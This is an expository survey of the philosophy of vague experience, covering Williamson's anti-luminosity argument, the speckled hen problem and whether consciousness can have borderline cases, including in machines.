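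Weatherson thinks it is an open question whether anyone's mind works like this. He also allows that Mr Davis may have a second belief that he feels cold, based on inner perception, which could be wrong near the boundary. When someone fills in a questionnaire or answers an experimenter, the answer seems more likely to express this second kind of belief. If so, people's reports about their feelings could be unreliable near the boundary even if Weatherson is right about luminosity.

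### Confidence just short of belief

Williamson himself defended the margin premise in terms of confidence rather than belief, so that the defence would work even if the belief stops exactly when the feeling does. On this version of safety, one knows something only if it is also true in all similar cases in which one is at most slightly less confident of it.

Berker argues against this using an imaginary unit of felt coldness, the freezon. The woman starts the morning at 50 freezons and ends it at −50, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in proportion, from 1 to 0. She feels cold above 30 freezons, and she believes that she does when her confidence is above 0.8, which is her confidence at 30 freezons. Her belief is therefore true for as long as it lasts. Just after it ends, though, she is still almost 0.8 confident of something false, so by Williamson's standard she did not know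 that she felt cold just before it ended. Berker thinks this is absurd, because her beliefs about whether she feels cold seem to be as reliable as they could be.

Srinivasan doubts that matching confidence to quantity makes anyone so reliable. Henry watches a glass fill, and his confidence that it is at least half full is 20 per cent when it is a fifth full and 80 per cent when it is four-fifths full. The answer is obvious in both cases, so Henry is a poor judge. Henrietta is a better one. As a glass empties, her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply and reaches 80 per cent, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. But immediately before that, she is 79 per cent confident of something false. Srinivasan thinks that she would then have some tendency to act on the falsehood, and that this undermines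 her claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

She supports this with the example of Mirra, who is looking at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra is 70 per cent confident that the first row is a row of barns, which is just enough for her to believe it, and 69 per cent confident that the second is. It sounds odd to say that she knows the first row is a row of barns, but that may be because a fake barn is not nearly a barn, so her 69 per cent is badly misplaced. A glass that is 49.9 per cent empty is very nearly half empty, so Henrietta's 79 per cent looks like a much smaller fault. Feelings near the boundary of cold are more like the glass than the barns.

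The disagreement is partly about how much to demand of a reliable person or device. To meet Williamson's standard all the way to the boundary, someone's confidence would have to drop suddenly there. Berker gives the example of a light that turns red when a room gets too warm. Any real light passes through intermediate shades as it changes colour, yet we still rely on such lights. Srinivasan replies that she does not demand perfection, since even Henry sometimes knows that the glass is at least half full. She adds that a creature whose confidence dropped suddenly could have luminous feelings, but she doesn't think we are such creatures.

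Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, accepts the standard for the sake of argument and still defends luminosity. He supposes that the woman can form a concept that contains the experience it refers to, much as a quotation contains the words it refers to. When she thinks "I am now undergoing *this*", the thought includes her present experience, so she cannot have the same thought without that experience. What she thinks is also about a particular time, so it does not become false a millisecond later, and she makes no error if she is slightly less confident of it then. This may be right about such thoughts, but they don't classify anything. She can think "I am now undergoing *this*" at any point in the morning and still wonder whether *this* is feeling cold. Such a thought also doesn't help a listener near the limit of hearing answer "Do you hear it?"

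### Smithies on what one's evidence supports

One could defend a weaker claim than luminosity. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if, whenever one is in it, one is in a position to believe with justification that one is, whether or not one can know it. False beliefs can be justified, so there is no obvious reason why justification should need a margin for error.

In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies thinks that this will not save the idea that we can always tell whether we have a feeling. Suppose the woman is always in a position to form a justified, true belief about whether she feels cold. Then she can never be justified in falsely believing that she feels cold, because she would also be in a position to justifiably believe that she does not. Her justification depends on the facts just as knowledge does, so Smithies argues that it also needs a margin for error. She has to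 base a justified belief on her evidence, and near the boundary she would be almost as confident without that evidence.

Smithies himself defends transparency by distinguishing what a person's evidence supports from what she is able to do with it. Her experience may represent a precise shade, say red-48, and so give her good reason to believe that it does. But if she cannot tell this shade from red-47 or red-49, she cannot properly base a belief on that reason. She is then in an epistemic position to know which shade her experience represents, but she lacks the capacity to take advantage of it. Similarly, the woman at the end of her cold spell may have all the evidence she needs. The story stipulated that she knows whatever she is in a position to know, but Smithies denies that this holds for epistemic positions, so he can keep transparency and still agree that she does not know that she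 feels cold.

Smithies also denies that the last moment at which the subject feels cold and the moment after it are close in the sense that matters for her evidence. Williamson assumes a sharp line between them, and if there is one, her evidence may change completely there even though she treats it as the same. Smithies says that he is assuming classical logic and semantics. If there is no sharp last moment of feeling cold, it is harder to see where her evidence could suddenly change. His kind of transparency also offers little reassurance about introspective reports, since they come from people with limited capacities.

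### Is belief an exception?

Philosophers have recently discussed whether belief might be luminous even if feeling cold is not. As Evans observed, someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain will think about the weather. So her confidence that she believes it need not fade gradually, even if her confidence in rain does. Suppose that she believes it will rain whenever she is at least 0.8 confident of rain. She might then be completely certain that she believes it when her confidence is at least 0.8, and completely certain that she doesn't when it is lower. Williamson's standard requires just this sort of sudden change. On a different proposal, her confidence that she believes it always equals her confidence in rain. She would then be like a display that always matches a thermometer's reading, so a margin for error would seem pointless.

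Both proposals have difficulties. The first proposal requires the sudden change to happen where belief begins, but "believes" is as vague as "cold". If there is no determinate point at which a growing suspicion of rain becomes a belief, there is none for the change either. The second proposal is open to Srinivasan's objection about Henrietta. At 0.79 the woman does not believe that it will rain, yet she is 0.79 confident that she believes it will.

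A more modest claim is that whenever one believes something, one is in a position to *believe* that one believes it. The case of Mr Magoo does not refute this claim. If we replace "knows" with "believes" throughout his reasoning, he ends up falsely believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which involves no contradiction.

### What follows from vagueness alone

A shorter argument against transparency does not rely on a margin for error. Suppose that at some point in the morning it is borderline whether the woman feels cold. By the law of excluded middle, either she feels cold or she does not. If feeling cold is transparent, she is in a position to know that she feels cold in the first case and that she does not in the second, so either way she is in a position to know whether she feels cold. But Preclusion, the principle that nobody is in a position to know the answer in a borderline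 case, implies that she is not. Therefore it is not borderline whether she feels cold. The same argument applies to any transparent condition, so if Preclusion holds, no transparent condition can have borderline cases.

Murali Ramachandran may have had something similar in mind. In *Anti-luminosity* he argues that Williamson's argument fails, but he offers "a simple refutation" of transparency, the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold or not. One can also attack transparency without mentioning vagueness. If there is a last millisecond at which someone feels cold, transparency requires her to be in a position to know at that millisecond that she feels cold and at the next that she does not, although she can't notice any change between them.

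The short argument does not refute luminosity as such, since it leaves open that feeling cold is luminous and only the *absence* of feeling cold is not, or the other way round. To show that feeling cold is not luminous, one would need a borderline case in which someone does feel cold. An epistemicist will usually accept that some borderline cases fall on the cold side of the hidden line. A supervaluationist will say that in a borderline case at least one half of transparency fails on every sharpening, but will not say which.

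Rejecting excluded middle does not block the argument, because the argument does not need it. In *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021), Crispin Wright models his treatment of vague words on intuitionist mathematics, and does not assume that every application of such a word is determinately true or false. But suppose the woman is not in a position to know that she feels cold. By transparency, she does not feel cold. If she is also not in a position to know that she does not feel cold, then by transparency it is not the case that she does not feel cold. These two results contradict each other, and an intuitionist accepts every step. An intuitionist who wants to keep transparency and borderline cases would have to reject Preclusion too.

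Kit Fine has developed a logic that allows another possibility. As Williamson explains in a review of his book, Fine expresses indeterminacy by denying a conjunction of instances of excluded middle. Applied to the cold morning, this means denying that at every millisecond the woman either feels cold or does not, without denying it of any particular millisecond. This view allows for indeterminacy in the morning as a whole even if no single moment is borderline. Fine applies the account to Williamson's argument against luminosity as well as to the sorites.

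A defender of transparency could also give up Preclusion, as Dorr did for reasons unrelated to feelings. The woman would then always be in a position to know whether she feels cold, but in a borderline case it would be indeterminate which answer she was in a position to know, and it would be odd to say that she could tell. Or the defender could keep Preclusion and deny that feeling cold has any borderline cases. The woman would then cross a sharp line at some point in the morning, and unlike with the epistemicist's hidden line, she would always be in a position to know whether she had crossed it.

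Those who give up transparency can still say that people know about their feelings in the clear cases. Smithies mentions several philosophers who defend such claims, for example that one is always in a position to know that one feels cold if one *determinately* does. This is compatible with the margin premise, provided that some moments of feeling cold lie between the last determinate one and the first moment of not feeling cold. In the model, suppose she determinately feels cold up to 48. Even if she can know that she feels cold in all of these cases, she cannot always know that she *determinately* does, because at 47 she determinately feels cold, but 49, where she does not, is within her margin.

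## Can an experience be of many speckles but of no particular number?

You glance at a speckled hen in good light. The side facing you has 47 speckles, all unobstructed. The hen looks as if it has many speckles, but it does not look as if it has exactly 47, or as if it has some number other than 47.

According to the usual story, Gilbert Ryle put this example to A. J. Ayer, although Richard Fumerton has given reasons to credit C. D. Broad instead. Ayer thought that when you see the hen, you are directly aware of a sense-datum, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* defines as a mind-dependent object that has exactly the properties it appears to have. Ryle asked how many speckles the sense-datum has. If it has 47, it has a property it does not appear to have. If it has no particular number, it is a very odd object, since anything with speckles ought to have some number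 of them.

Ayer was willing to say that the sense-datum has many speckles but no definite number. Chisholm (1942) compared this to saying that victory will come in 1943 but not in any month of that year. The comparison is fair if there is a speckled object in the mind. Lee still defends such objects in *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024), likening them to pictures inside one's head. But suppose seeing the hen is more like making a prediction about it. Someone can predict victory in 1943 without naming a month or ruling any out. Similarly, an experience could represent the hen as having many speckles without representing it as having 47 or as not having 47. Fumerton rejects this view of experience, but says that if it were true, he is not sure how the problem would arise.

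Chisholm thought the more serious difficulty was about knowledge. He wrote that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice" (quoted in the Futility Closet blog post *Certainty*, 2024).

### Why "three" but not "47"?

Classical foundationalists hold that experience can justify beliefs about itself without help from any other belief. If you see a hen with three speckles, you are justified in believing that your experience is of three speckles. But if your experience of a hen with 47 speckles is just as determinately of 47, foundationalists need to explain why it does not justify you in believing that it is of 47.

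Ernest Sosa attributes the difference to ability, since most people can reliably recognise three speckles at a glance but not 47. On his view, a justified belief must be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, and must come from an ability that tends to produce safe beliefs. The second condition rules out lucky guesses. If you guess that your experience is of 47 speckles, and it would still have been of 47 in all similar cases, your guess is safe. But you are not justified, because guessing doesn't tend to produce safe beliefs.

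Acquaintance theorists, who think that direct awareness of an experience justifies beliefs about it, have tried to explain the difference between the three-speckle and 47-speckle cases without appealing to reliability. For a belief to be justified in this way, Fumerton requires a person to be aware of the feature of her experience, of her thought about it, and of the fit between the two. You can be aware that the thought "three speckles" fits your experience, but you aren't aware of such a fit for "47 speckles".

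People differ in which thoughts they can match to their experiences in this way. Oliver Sacks described autistic twins who saw a pile of matches on the floor and quickly recognised that there were 111, apparently by seeing three groups of 37. Suppose you had the same experience as one of the twins. He would be justified in believing that the experience was of 111 matches, but you would not. Richard Feldman suggests that people like the twins have information connecting a look they can recognise with a number. Michael Pace objects that although information has to be true, a person can have it without being justified in accepting it. We could add that the twin must be justified in accepting it, but then his belief about the number seems to rest on another belief, whereas foundationalists wanted it to rest on the experience alone.

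Pace is not satisfied with Sosa's theory either. In his example, a defective process gives Sue a habit of classifying certain experiences as azure. The habit turns out to be reliable, and she doesn't infer her beliefs from anything, so they seem to be justified on Sosa's theory. Pace finds this highly counterintuitive. If he is right, justification requires more than reliability. But Sue's case does not support the view that a feature's mere presence in experience is enough.

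The dispute depends on the assumption that your experience is determinately of 47 speckles. Sosa defends this assumption with a triangle of dots, in which the top row has two dots and each row below has one more. Each row looks one dot longer than the row above, and the first few rows seem to have a definite number of dots, so he concludes that the last row also seems to have a definite number. But you can see that a row sticks out by one dot without seeing how many dots are in either row. Pace also doubts the argument, because from some distances you cannot attend to every dot in a long row.

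### All the speckles, or each of them?

Michael Tye holds that you cannot see a thing if you cannot attend to it. He thinks you see all the speckles without seeing each one, which is why the hen does not look as if it has 47 speckles. Fred Dretske thinks you do see each speckle but miss the number, because being aware of the number means being aware of the fact that there are that many speckles, and you have not counted.

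Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, argues that Tye and Dretske are each right about some cases. A distant flock of geese may look like a dark cloud, and you see no geese. When the flock comes closer, you see dots too small and numerous to track, and Tye's description fits. When it is closer still, you can attend to any goose you like, though not to all of them at once, and Dretske's description fits. If there are only five geese and they are very near, you may see that there are five. The puzzle arises only at the two middle distances.

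In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton traces the puzzle to the "pictorialist" assumption that we see general properties only by seeing more specific ones. In a picture, a hen has many speckles because the artist has painted each one. Munton argues that vision often works differently. It starts from uncertainty and can acquire general information without anything more specific. For example, it can form an impression of how numerous a group is without counting or representing its members one by one.

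This also simply answers the question about justification. Your experience does not justify you in believing that there are 47 speckles because it does not contain that information. An experience of three speckles does contain the number, and so perhaps does the twin's experience of the matches. If so, he does not have the same experience as you, and Sosa's opponents need not explain how the same experience can justify one person and not another. The answer is most convincing at Tye's distance and less so at Dretske's, where every speckle is in plain view and the number is at least available to anyone who counts.

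Fantl and Howell resist the idea that mental images can be indeterminate. They point out that the imagined hen appears to have a determinate number of speckles. If the image is in fact indeterminate, it is not as it appears, so people can be wrong about their own images, which is a problem for anyone who uses indeterminacy to keep introspection infallible. But an experience can represent the hen as having *some* definite number of speckles without representing it as having any particular number. If the image does this, the appearance is correct.

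### Unspecific content and vague content

An experience that represents no particular number of speckles is unspecific, but it may still be precise. Suppose your experience represents a hen as having between 40 and 60 speckles. It is accurate if there are 60 and inaccurate if there are 61. If it instead represents the hen as having *about* 50 speckles, there may be no exact number at which it stops being accurate.

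| Speckles on the hen | "Exactly 47" | "Between 40 and 60" | "About 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| 50 | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| 60 | Inaccurate | Accurate | Borderline |
| 61 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Borderline |
| 100 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Munton's account explains how an experience can be unspecific, but it is compatible with either of the last two columns. McKee argues that some experiences are vague in the way that some statements are. If someone says that a hen has about fifty speckles and you count 60, you may still not know whether to call the statement accurate. Similarly, McKee thinks, if you glance at the hen and then count 60 speckles, you may be unable to say whether the hen was the way it looked, although you now know everything relevant about the hen.

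McKee gives two other kinds of example. If you take off your glasses and look at the edge of a table, there may be positions of the edge at which it is borderline whether your blurred experience is accurate. If you look at a scarf in a dim room, there may be shades of the scarf for which it is borderline whether your experience of its color is accurate. Hearing a drum roll and wondering how many beats it had is much like seeing the speckled hen.

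One could object that the experience represents a precise range, perhaps 40 to 60 speckles, but introspection can't tell you where the range ends. An epistemicist will accept this and say the same about the phrase "about fifty". McKee's view can accommodate that, since the claim is that experiences are vague in the way that words are, whatever the correct theory of vagueness is. People who are not epistemicists need some other reason to think that experiences have sharp boundaries when words do not, and it is hard to see what that reason would be. If an experience represents 50 speckles because brain states like it tend to occur in front of about 50 things, that tendency is unlikely to determine a range that ends at exactly 60.

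Theories of vagueness may still need adjustment before they apply to experience. Supervaluationists often say that words are vague because speakers have never decided exactly what the words mean. But nobody decides what an experience represents, and animals without language have experiences too. McKee suggests the more general idea that something is vague when the facts that give it its content do not fully settle what that content is.

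On another rival explanation, experience assigns degrees of confidence to precise possibilities. A glance at the hen might give a little confidence to 47 speckles, a little more to 50 and hardly any to 80. *Uncertainty in Blurry Vision* (2024) explains blur in terms of perceptual uncertainty, while accepting that blurry experiences have borderline elements and lack boundaries. Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, objects that confidence cannot explain why different vague experiences feel different. When a short-sighted person looks at a clock without glasses, the hour hand seems to have a halo, but a cup at the edge of vision does not. The hen is also a problem for this explanation, because confidence spread over forty numbers leaves only a little for 50, yet a hen with 50 speckles would be just the way it looked.

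### Vagueness and what an experience is like

Representationalists hold that what an experience is like corresponds to what it represents. In the strong form of the view, for every way an experience can feel, there is some property that a person's experience attributes to things if and only if it feels that way. In *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*, Perkins and Bayne argue that vague content is a problem for this view.

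In their example, Avril sees a dark red canvas out of the corner of her eye. Across a series of situations, the canvas is very slightly less red each time, until it is bright orange, but her experience stays exactly the same. Her experience is accurate at the start of the series, inaccurate at the end, and a borderline case of accuracy somewhere in the middle.

To explain this, Perkins and Bayne adopt a form of supervaluationism on which every property is precise, and a word is vague when it is unsettled which property it stands for. They hold that it is similarly unsettled which precise colour property Avril's experience attributes to the canvas.

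1. Avril determinately has an experience with a certain overall feel, because having that feel is a property and all properties are precise.
2. If representationalism is determinately true, there is a property such that, determinately, her experience has that feel if and only if it attributes that property.
3. So there is a property that her experience determinately attributes, and it must include a colour.
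4. But it is unsettled which colour property her experience attributes, so there is no such property.

A representationalist could reply that there are vague properties. Avril's experience would determinately attribute a vague colour to the canvas, and it would be borderline whether the canvas had it. Perkins rejects this reply in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, the longer version of the argument. People often believe in vague properties because it is vague whether 20 is small, from which they infer that there is a property 20 is a borderline case of having. Perkins compares "it is vague whether" to "it is contingent whether", which does not allow inferences of this form. For instance, it is contingent whether the number of cats in a given street is even, but there is no number such that it is contingent whether *that number* is even.

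Du accepts the proof and retreats to a weaker representationalism, on which two experiences that represent the same things in the same way must feel the same, but two that feel the same may represent different things. Perkins and Bayne agree their argument does not refute this view. McKee thinks it does not refute even the strong view. If no properties are vague, only sentences can be, so "determinately" has to apply to sentences. But steps 2 and 3 concern a property that an experience determinately attributes, however anyone describes it. Perkins and Bayne need to explain what this means, and until they do, representationalists have little reason to abandon the strong view.

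The first step is that every property is precise. Even if that is true, it may be unsettled which property the word "conscious" stands for, so the step does not rule out borderline cases of consciousness. Perkins himself thinks there is good initial reason to believe in them.

### How many stripes did the tiger have?

Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?*, considers a case where, unlike with a speckled hen, you cannot go back and count. He dreams of stroking a tiger and wonders afterwards how many stripes it had. He is certain it did not have 3 or 300, and he thinks numbers around 60 are the most likely, but there is no number he believes it had.

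Three plausible claims cannot all be true: the dream contained an image of a tiger with a determinate number of stripes, Fink does not know the number, and people know every feature of their own experiences. Someone who thinks that dreams are false memories formed on waking might deny that there was any image. One could also say that the image had a determinate number of stripes that Fink doesn't know, or that it had stripes but no particular number of them.

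Fink considers the last of these the weakest. He thinks that an image represents things by resembling them, and that only a concrete thing can resemble anything in the way it looks. He uses a drawing of Tony the Tiger, the cereal mascot, to show that a concrete image can still leave some matters open. Part of Tony's body is out of sight, so the drawing does not settle how many stripes he has, even though it contains 13 that anyone can count.

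The question "How many stripes?" can therefore be about the dream-tiger or about the image. The question about the tiger need not have an answer, just as there need not be a fact about Sherlock Holmes's blood type, but the question about the image must have one if a dream contains something like a drawing. Rick Grush has proposed that experience is neither picture-like nor sentence-like, and can present something as clear without presenting the details. Fink replies that a representation either works by resemblance or does not, so there is no third format. Even if he is right, dreams might not work by resemblance in every respect. Munton's point about general information also applies to dreams, since a brain that can register "many stripes" without registering each one could presumably do so while dreaming. So Fink's question may have no answer, and he may not be missing any fact about his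 own mind.

Fink also warns against confusing this kind of indeterminacy with vagueness. "Has 42 stripes" has no borderline cases, except when it is unclear whether some mark counts as a stripe. That is correct, but the dream may also be vague. It could be borderline whether a real tiger with 75 clear stripes matched the one in the dream.

### Reporting a vague experience

An experience can determinately occur even when it is borderline whether it is accurate. Suppose the hen grows speckles one at a time while your experience of it stays the same. At 50 speckles you are determinately having an experience, and it is accurate. At 60 its accuracy is borderline, but nothing about you has changed, so you are still determinately having it. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, similarly distinguishes beliefs with vague contents from cases in which it is vague whether someone has a belief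 at all. An argument that it is indeterminate whether someone is having any experience would have to start from something other than the vagueness of what she sees.

If your experience was of about 50 speckles, then "it looked as if there were about fifty" is a complete and correct report of how many there seemed to be. Saying "I don't know how many there seemed to be" would wrongly suggest that you had missed something, as "I don't know" did about Dorr's glass. An experimenter who insists on a number may get the answer "52". This could be a good estimate of how many speckles the hen has, and a reason to change one's beliefs about the hen, but it is not a report that the hen looked as if it had 52. Even "between 40 and 60" may imply that the experience had precise limits when it did not.

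García-Carpintero's *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents* discusses a problem that Stephen Schiffer raises for supervaluationists about vague reports. Al points and says, "Ben was there." Bob later points in the same direction and says, "Al said that Ben was there." According to Schiffer, supervaluationists have to say that Bob's report is true only if Al said, of each of the countless precise regions that "there" might refer to, that Ben was in it. Al surely didn't say that. Supervaluationists could reply that we should sharpen Al's "there" and Bob's "there" together, so that on each sharpening both refer to the same region.

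This reply helps less with the hen, because the report puts a nonverbal experience into words. The phrase "about fifty" may not be vague over the same range of numbers as the experience. You may hesitate between saying that the hen looked as if it had about fifty speckles and saying about fifty-five, and it may be borderline whether "about fifty-five" is correct. If so, Preclusion implies that you are not in a position to know whether it is correct, even though you know that you saw a speckled hen.

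## Can it be indeterminate whether one is conscious at all?

Someone who glances at a speckled hen or strains to hear a faint tone is plainly conscious, even if exactly what she sees or hears is unsettled. A garden snail is a harder case. There may be a fact about whether there is something it is like to be a snail, which nobody has discovered. Or the snail may be a borderline case, so that the question has no determinate answer.

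Schwitzgebel argues that borderline cases of consciousness probably exist, though he does not claim to know which creatures they are. His argument starts from four possible answers to the question of which things are conscious, and it does not rely on anyone's memory of having been in a borderline state.

1. Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
2. Everything is conscious (panpsychism).
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them (saltation).
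4. Some things are conscious and others are not, with borderline cases in between (indeterminacy).

One of the four must be true, so anyone who rejects the first three has to accept the fourth. Epistemicists again have to ask whether "conscious" is like "green".

Few people accept either of the first two answers, but Schwitzgebel adds that accepting them may not help. A panpsychist who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say whether every pair of electrons, and every scattered collection of particles, is a conscious system too. If the answer is always yes, each particle in your body belongs to an absurdly large number of conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some collections are conscious, so they also need a boundary. Eliminativists usually object to a particular idea of consciousness, for instance as something immaterial or infallibly known. They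 can still accept that people in pain have some psychological property that stones lack. We can then ask whether that property has a sharp boundary, and eliminativists have little reason to mind if it doesn't.

### The case against a sharp line

Whether a man is bald depends on how much hair he has, and no particular number of hairs is the obvious cutoff. According to Schwitzgebel, most naturalistic theories imply that consciousness is similar. On global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for use in functions such as memory, speech and planning. Other theories require flexible learning or an ability to represent one's own mental states. All of these come in degrees. A jellyfish uses neural signals to coordinate the movements of its whole body, but workspace theory doesn't specify whether that is enough broadcasting for consciousness.

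Consciousness could have a sharp boundary even if it depends on something that comes in degrees. Weight comes in degrees, but "weighs more than a kilogram" is precise. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once proposed that consciousness involves neural oscillations of about 40 hertz, and a physicalist could make this precise by requiring between 39 and 41 hertz. But she would have to explain why 40.99 hertz is enough for consciousness and 41.01 is not, when nothing else important changes between them, and anyone else who believes in a sharp boundary also needs some reason to expect one.

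Consciousness might appear suddenly, much as water cools without changing much and then freezes. But even freezing takes time, and anyone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible needs an instantaneous transition. Schwitzgebel's main objection is that a sudden transition should bring other sudden changes with it, just as freezing makes water hard enough to rest a coin on. We would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change suddenly and together, and they do not always do so. Waking up is often sudden, but consciousness does not begin there, because dreams are experiences too. It does not seem to begin with REM sleep either, since people also report dreams from other stages of sleep. Patients under general anaesthetic pass through various intermediate states and are sometimes conscious. No one has found a moment at which a fetus or an infant suddenly changes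 in all the relevant ways.

A defender of the sharp line could reply that consciousness always begins suddenly, even when nothing else does. But then it would be hard to see what difference consciousness makes to what people do, or how anyone could tell when it begins. She would do better to question the evidence, since finer measurements might reveal sudden changes that researchers have missed. However, she needs a sudden change in every case. Experiments showing that people *usually* become aware of a stimulus suddenly would establish only that borderline cases are uncommon.

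The change might also be sudden but tiny. Having a penny is different from having no money, though it makes almost no difference to what one can buy. Charles Siewert imagined a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot, which then disappears. If the simplest conscious creatures have only this much experience, we should not expect its arrival to have large effects. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view and objects that it is hard to find a creature that fits it. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience at all, we would expect it to experience more than a dot. The same goes for ants and snails. David Chalmers extended similar reasoning to systems as simple as thermostats, and a view on which thermostats are conscious is close to panpsychism.

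This part of the argument is less convincing, because a creature's experience may be much poorer than its senses. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, mentions research in which people report no experience of the visual processing that guides their hand movements. Perhaps nearly all of a lizard's vision is like that. But one such lizard would not rule out borderline cases. For that, every route into consciousness, including waking from dreamless sleep or recovering from an anaesthetic, would have to pass through some minimal experience like the grey dot. As Schwitzgebel points out, the states in between are complicated, and they don't seem likely to produce exactly one dot.

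### Snails, fetuses and machines

Where to expect borderline cases depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If consciousness requires flexible learning, bees may be conscious, sea hares may not be, and land snails may be borderline. If it requires a sophisticated ability to represent oneself, social mammals and birds may be the borderline cases. A fertilised egg is presumably not conscious and a newborn baby presumably is, so a fetus may be borderline for part of its development. People may also pass through borderline states as they fall asleep or come round from an anaesthetic.

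Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, gives a longer list of borderline cases that includes octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage fetuses and some patients in a vegetative state. But Chin calls them borderline because we hesitate over whether they are conscious, and explicitly leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter. We might hesitate over frogs, for example, only because we know too little about them.

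Someone who is clearly conscious may still have a particular state that is a borderline case of a conscious state. When an experimenter flashes an image and then masks it with another, most people see the first image if it lasts 200 milliseconds, but usually not if it lasts only 30. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether there was an image. They may simply not know what they experienced. But suppose consciousness consists in being available for report, and someone could report the image in response to one question but not another. It might then be indeterminate whether the image was available enough for them to have consciously seen it. Schwitzgebel suggests something similar about the hum of a refrigerator or the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes when one is attending to something else.

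*Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (Schwitzgebel 2026) considers how indeterminacy might arise in machines, if machines can be conscious at all. According to Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, information in the human brain either "ignites" and becomes available to all the relevant processes, or fails to ignite. A machine could work differently. For example, a robot might send information about walking to one part of its system and information about speech to another, with few connections between them, so that some information would be available to certain processes and not to others. Schwitzgebel compares human brains to basketball, in which it is usually clear whether the ball has gone through the hoop, but unclear cases could be common in a system with a different design.

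Partial availability is itself determinate, since an engineer could list exactly which processes receive the information. It creates a borderline case only if consciousness requires availability to *enough* processes and nothing settles how many are enough. The same designs might make it indeterminate how many conscious subjects there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (2025) that the number of subjects need not be a determinate whole number.

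Schwitzgebel also wonders whether people are more like such machines than they suppose. Much of what happens outside attention might be borderline conscious, and introspection and memory might make it seem determinate when it was not. If so, people's confidence that their experiences are always either definitely present or definitely absent would be poor evidence for that view.

### "Conscious" and "whale oil"

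Papineau also thinks it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious. He thinks this is because it is unsettled which property the word "conscious" stands for, not because consciousness comes in degrees.

Papineau is a materialist, so he thinks that pain is some material property. Suppose scientists try to discover which one by looking for a property that people have whenever they say they are in pain and lack whenever they say they are not. They will be able to rule out many candidates, but more than one will remain. For instance, human brain tissue may have a physical property, P, and a structural property, S, which is the way the tissue is organised. In humans the two always occur together, but a double of you made of silicon could have S without P. The double would feel pain when pricked if pain is S, but not if pain is P. Asking the double would not settle the question, because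 it has the same structure as you and will say "I am in pain" either way.

Papineau thinks it is indeterminate whether the double is in pain, rather than a hidden fact. He borrows an example from Ned Block about an Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil, there was probably no answer to whether the old word applied to it. Speakers had used the word only for stuff that was both chemically whale oil and useful in the right way, so nothing had determined which of these mattered. Similarly, we learned to use "pain" for humans, who have both P and S, so nothing has determined which of the two matters. Papineau thinks the same is true of "conscious", so it is indeterminate whether the double is conscious at all.

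Chalmers argues that a silicon double would be conscious. He imagines replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If you ended up without experience, your experience must either have faded while you went on insisting that nothing had changed, or have vanished when you received one particular chip. Chalmers finds both implausible. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) resists this argument partly by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries. If it does, there need not be a chip that determinately ends your experience.

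The double has S in full and P not at all, so unlike the snail, it is not halfway along a scale. We could therefore settle Papineau's question and still face Schwitzgebel's. If everyone agreed that "conscious" refers to global broadcasting in any material, the double would be conscious, but it might still be indeterminate whether a snail had enough broadcasting. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is unsettled in Papineau's way, since he thinks it refers to an obvious property that clear examples of experience share. But his argument would still work if Papineau were right, as long as each candidate property had its own borderline cases.

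One might object that there must be a fact about how things are for the double. Papineau agrees, and says that the vagueness is in our concept, which does not settle whether the double's "mode of being" is enough like ours. This works well for pain, because the double could have a definite feeling that was a borderline case of pain. It works less well for consciousness, because if there is a definite way things are *for* the double, it seems to be conscious already. Papineau can avoid this by using "mode of being" in a sense that applies even to stones, as he sometimes does, but then he is not addressing the objector's question. He would reply that the question seems to have an answer only because we keep thinking of experience as something over and above properties like P and S. A materialist can reasonably say this, but it will not persuade anyone else.

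Chin argues that biologists can legitimately choose between several definitions of "species" to suit their research, and that scientists who study consciousness could do the same when several properties fit the clear cases equally well. Chalmers would object that whether a mouse has experiences is not for scientists to decide, but if Papineau is right, they would only be deciding whether to call the mouse "conscious".

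### Can a light be half on?

The main reason to doubt that borderline consciousness exists is that it seems unimaginable. A faint or confused experience is still an experience. If you try to imagine a state halfway between dreamless sleep and a dream, you will probably imagine either nothing or a hazy experience, and there is determinately something it is like to have a hazy experience. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have developed this thought into detailed arguments, and Geoffrey Hall has replied to them. Schwitzgebel replies that it is impossible to know what a borderline state would be like, because there is not determinately anything it would be like.

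In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) tries to explain away the apparent examples of borderline consciousness. If you slowly increase a dose of morphine until your pain turns into pleasure, some feelings along the way may be hard to classify, but it is never unclear whether you are feeling anything. For faint sounds, Tye again appeals to the experience of silence, now with experimental support. People judge one long sound to be longer than two short ones that take up the same time, and Goh, Phillips and Firestone found the same illusion when they replaced the sounds with silences. This is good evidence that people can perceive silence. But the people in all these examples are awake, so the examples do not show that someone who drifts into a dreamless sleep goes on experiencing silence until some exact moment.

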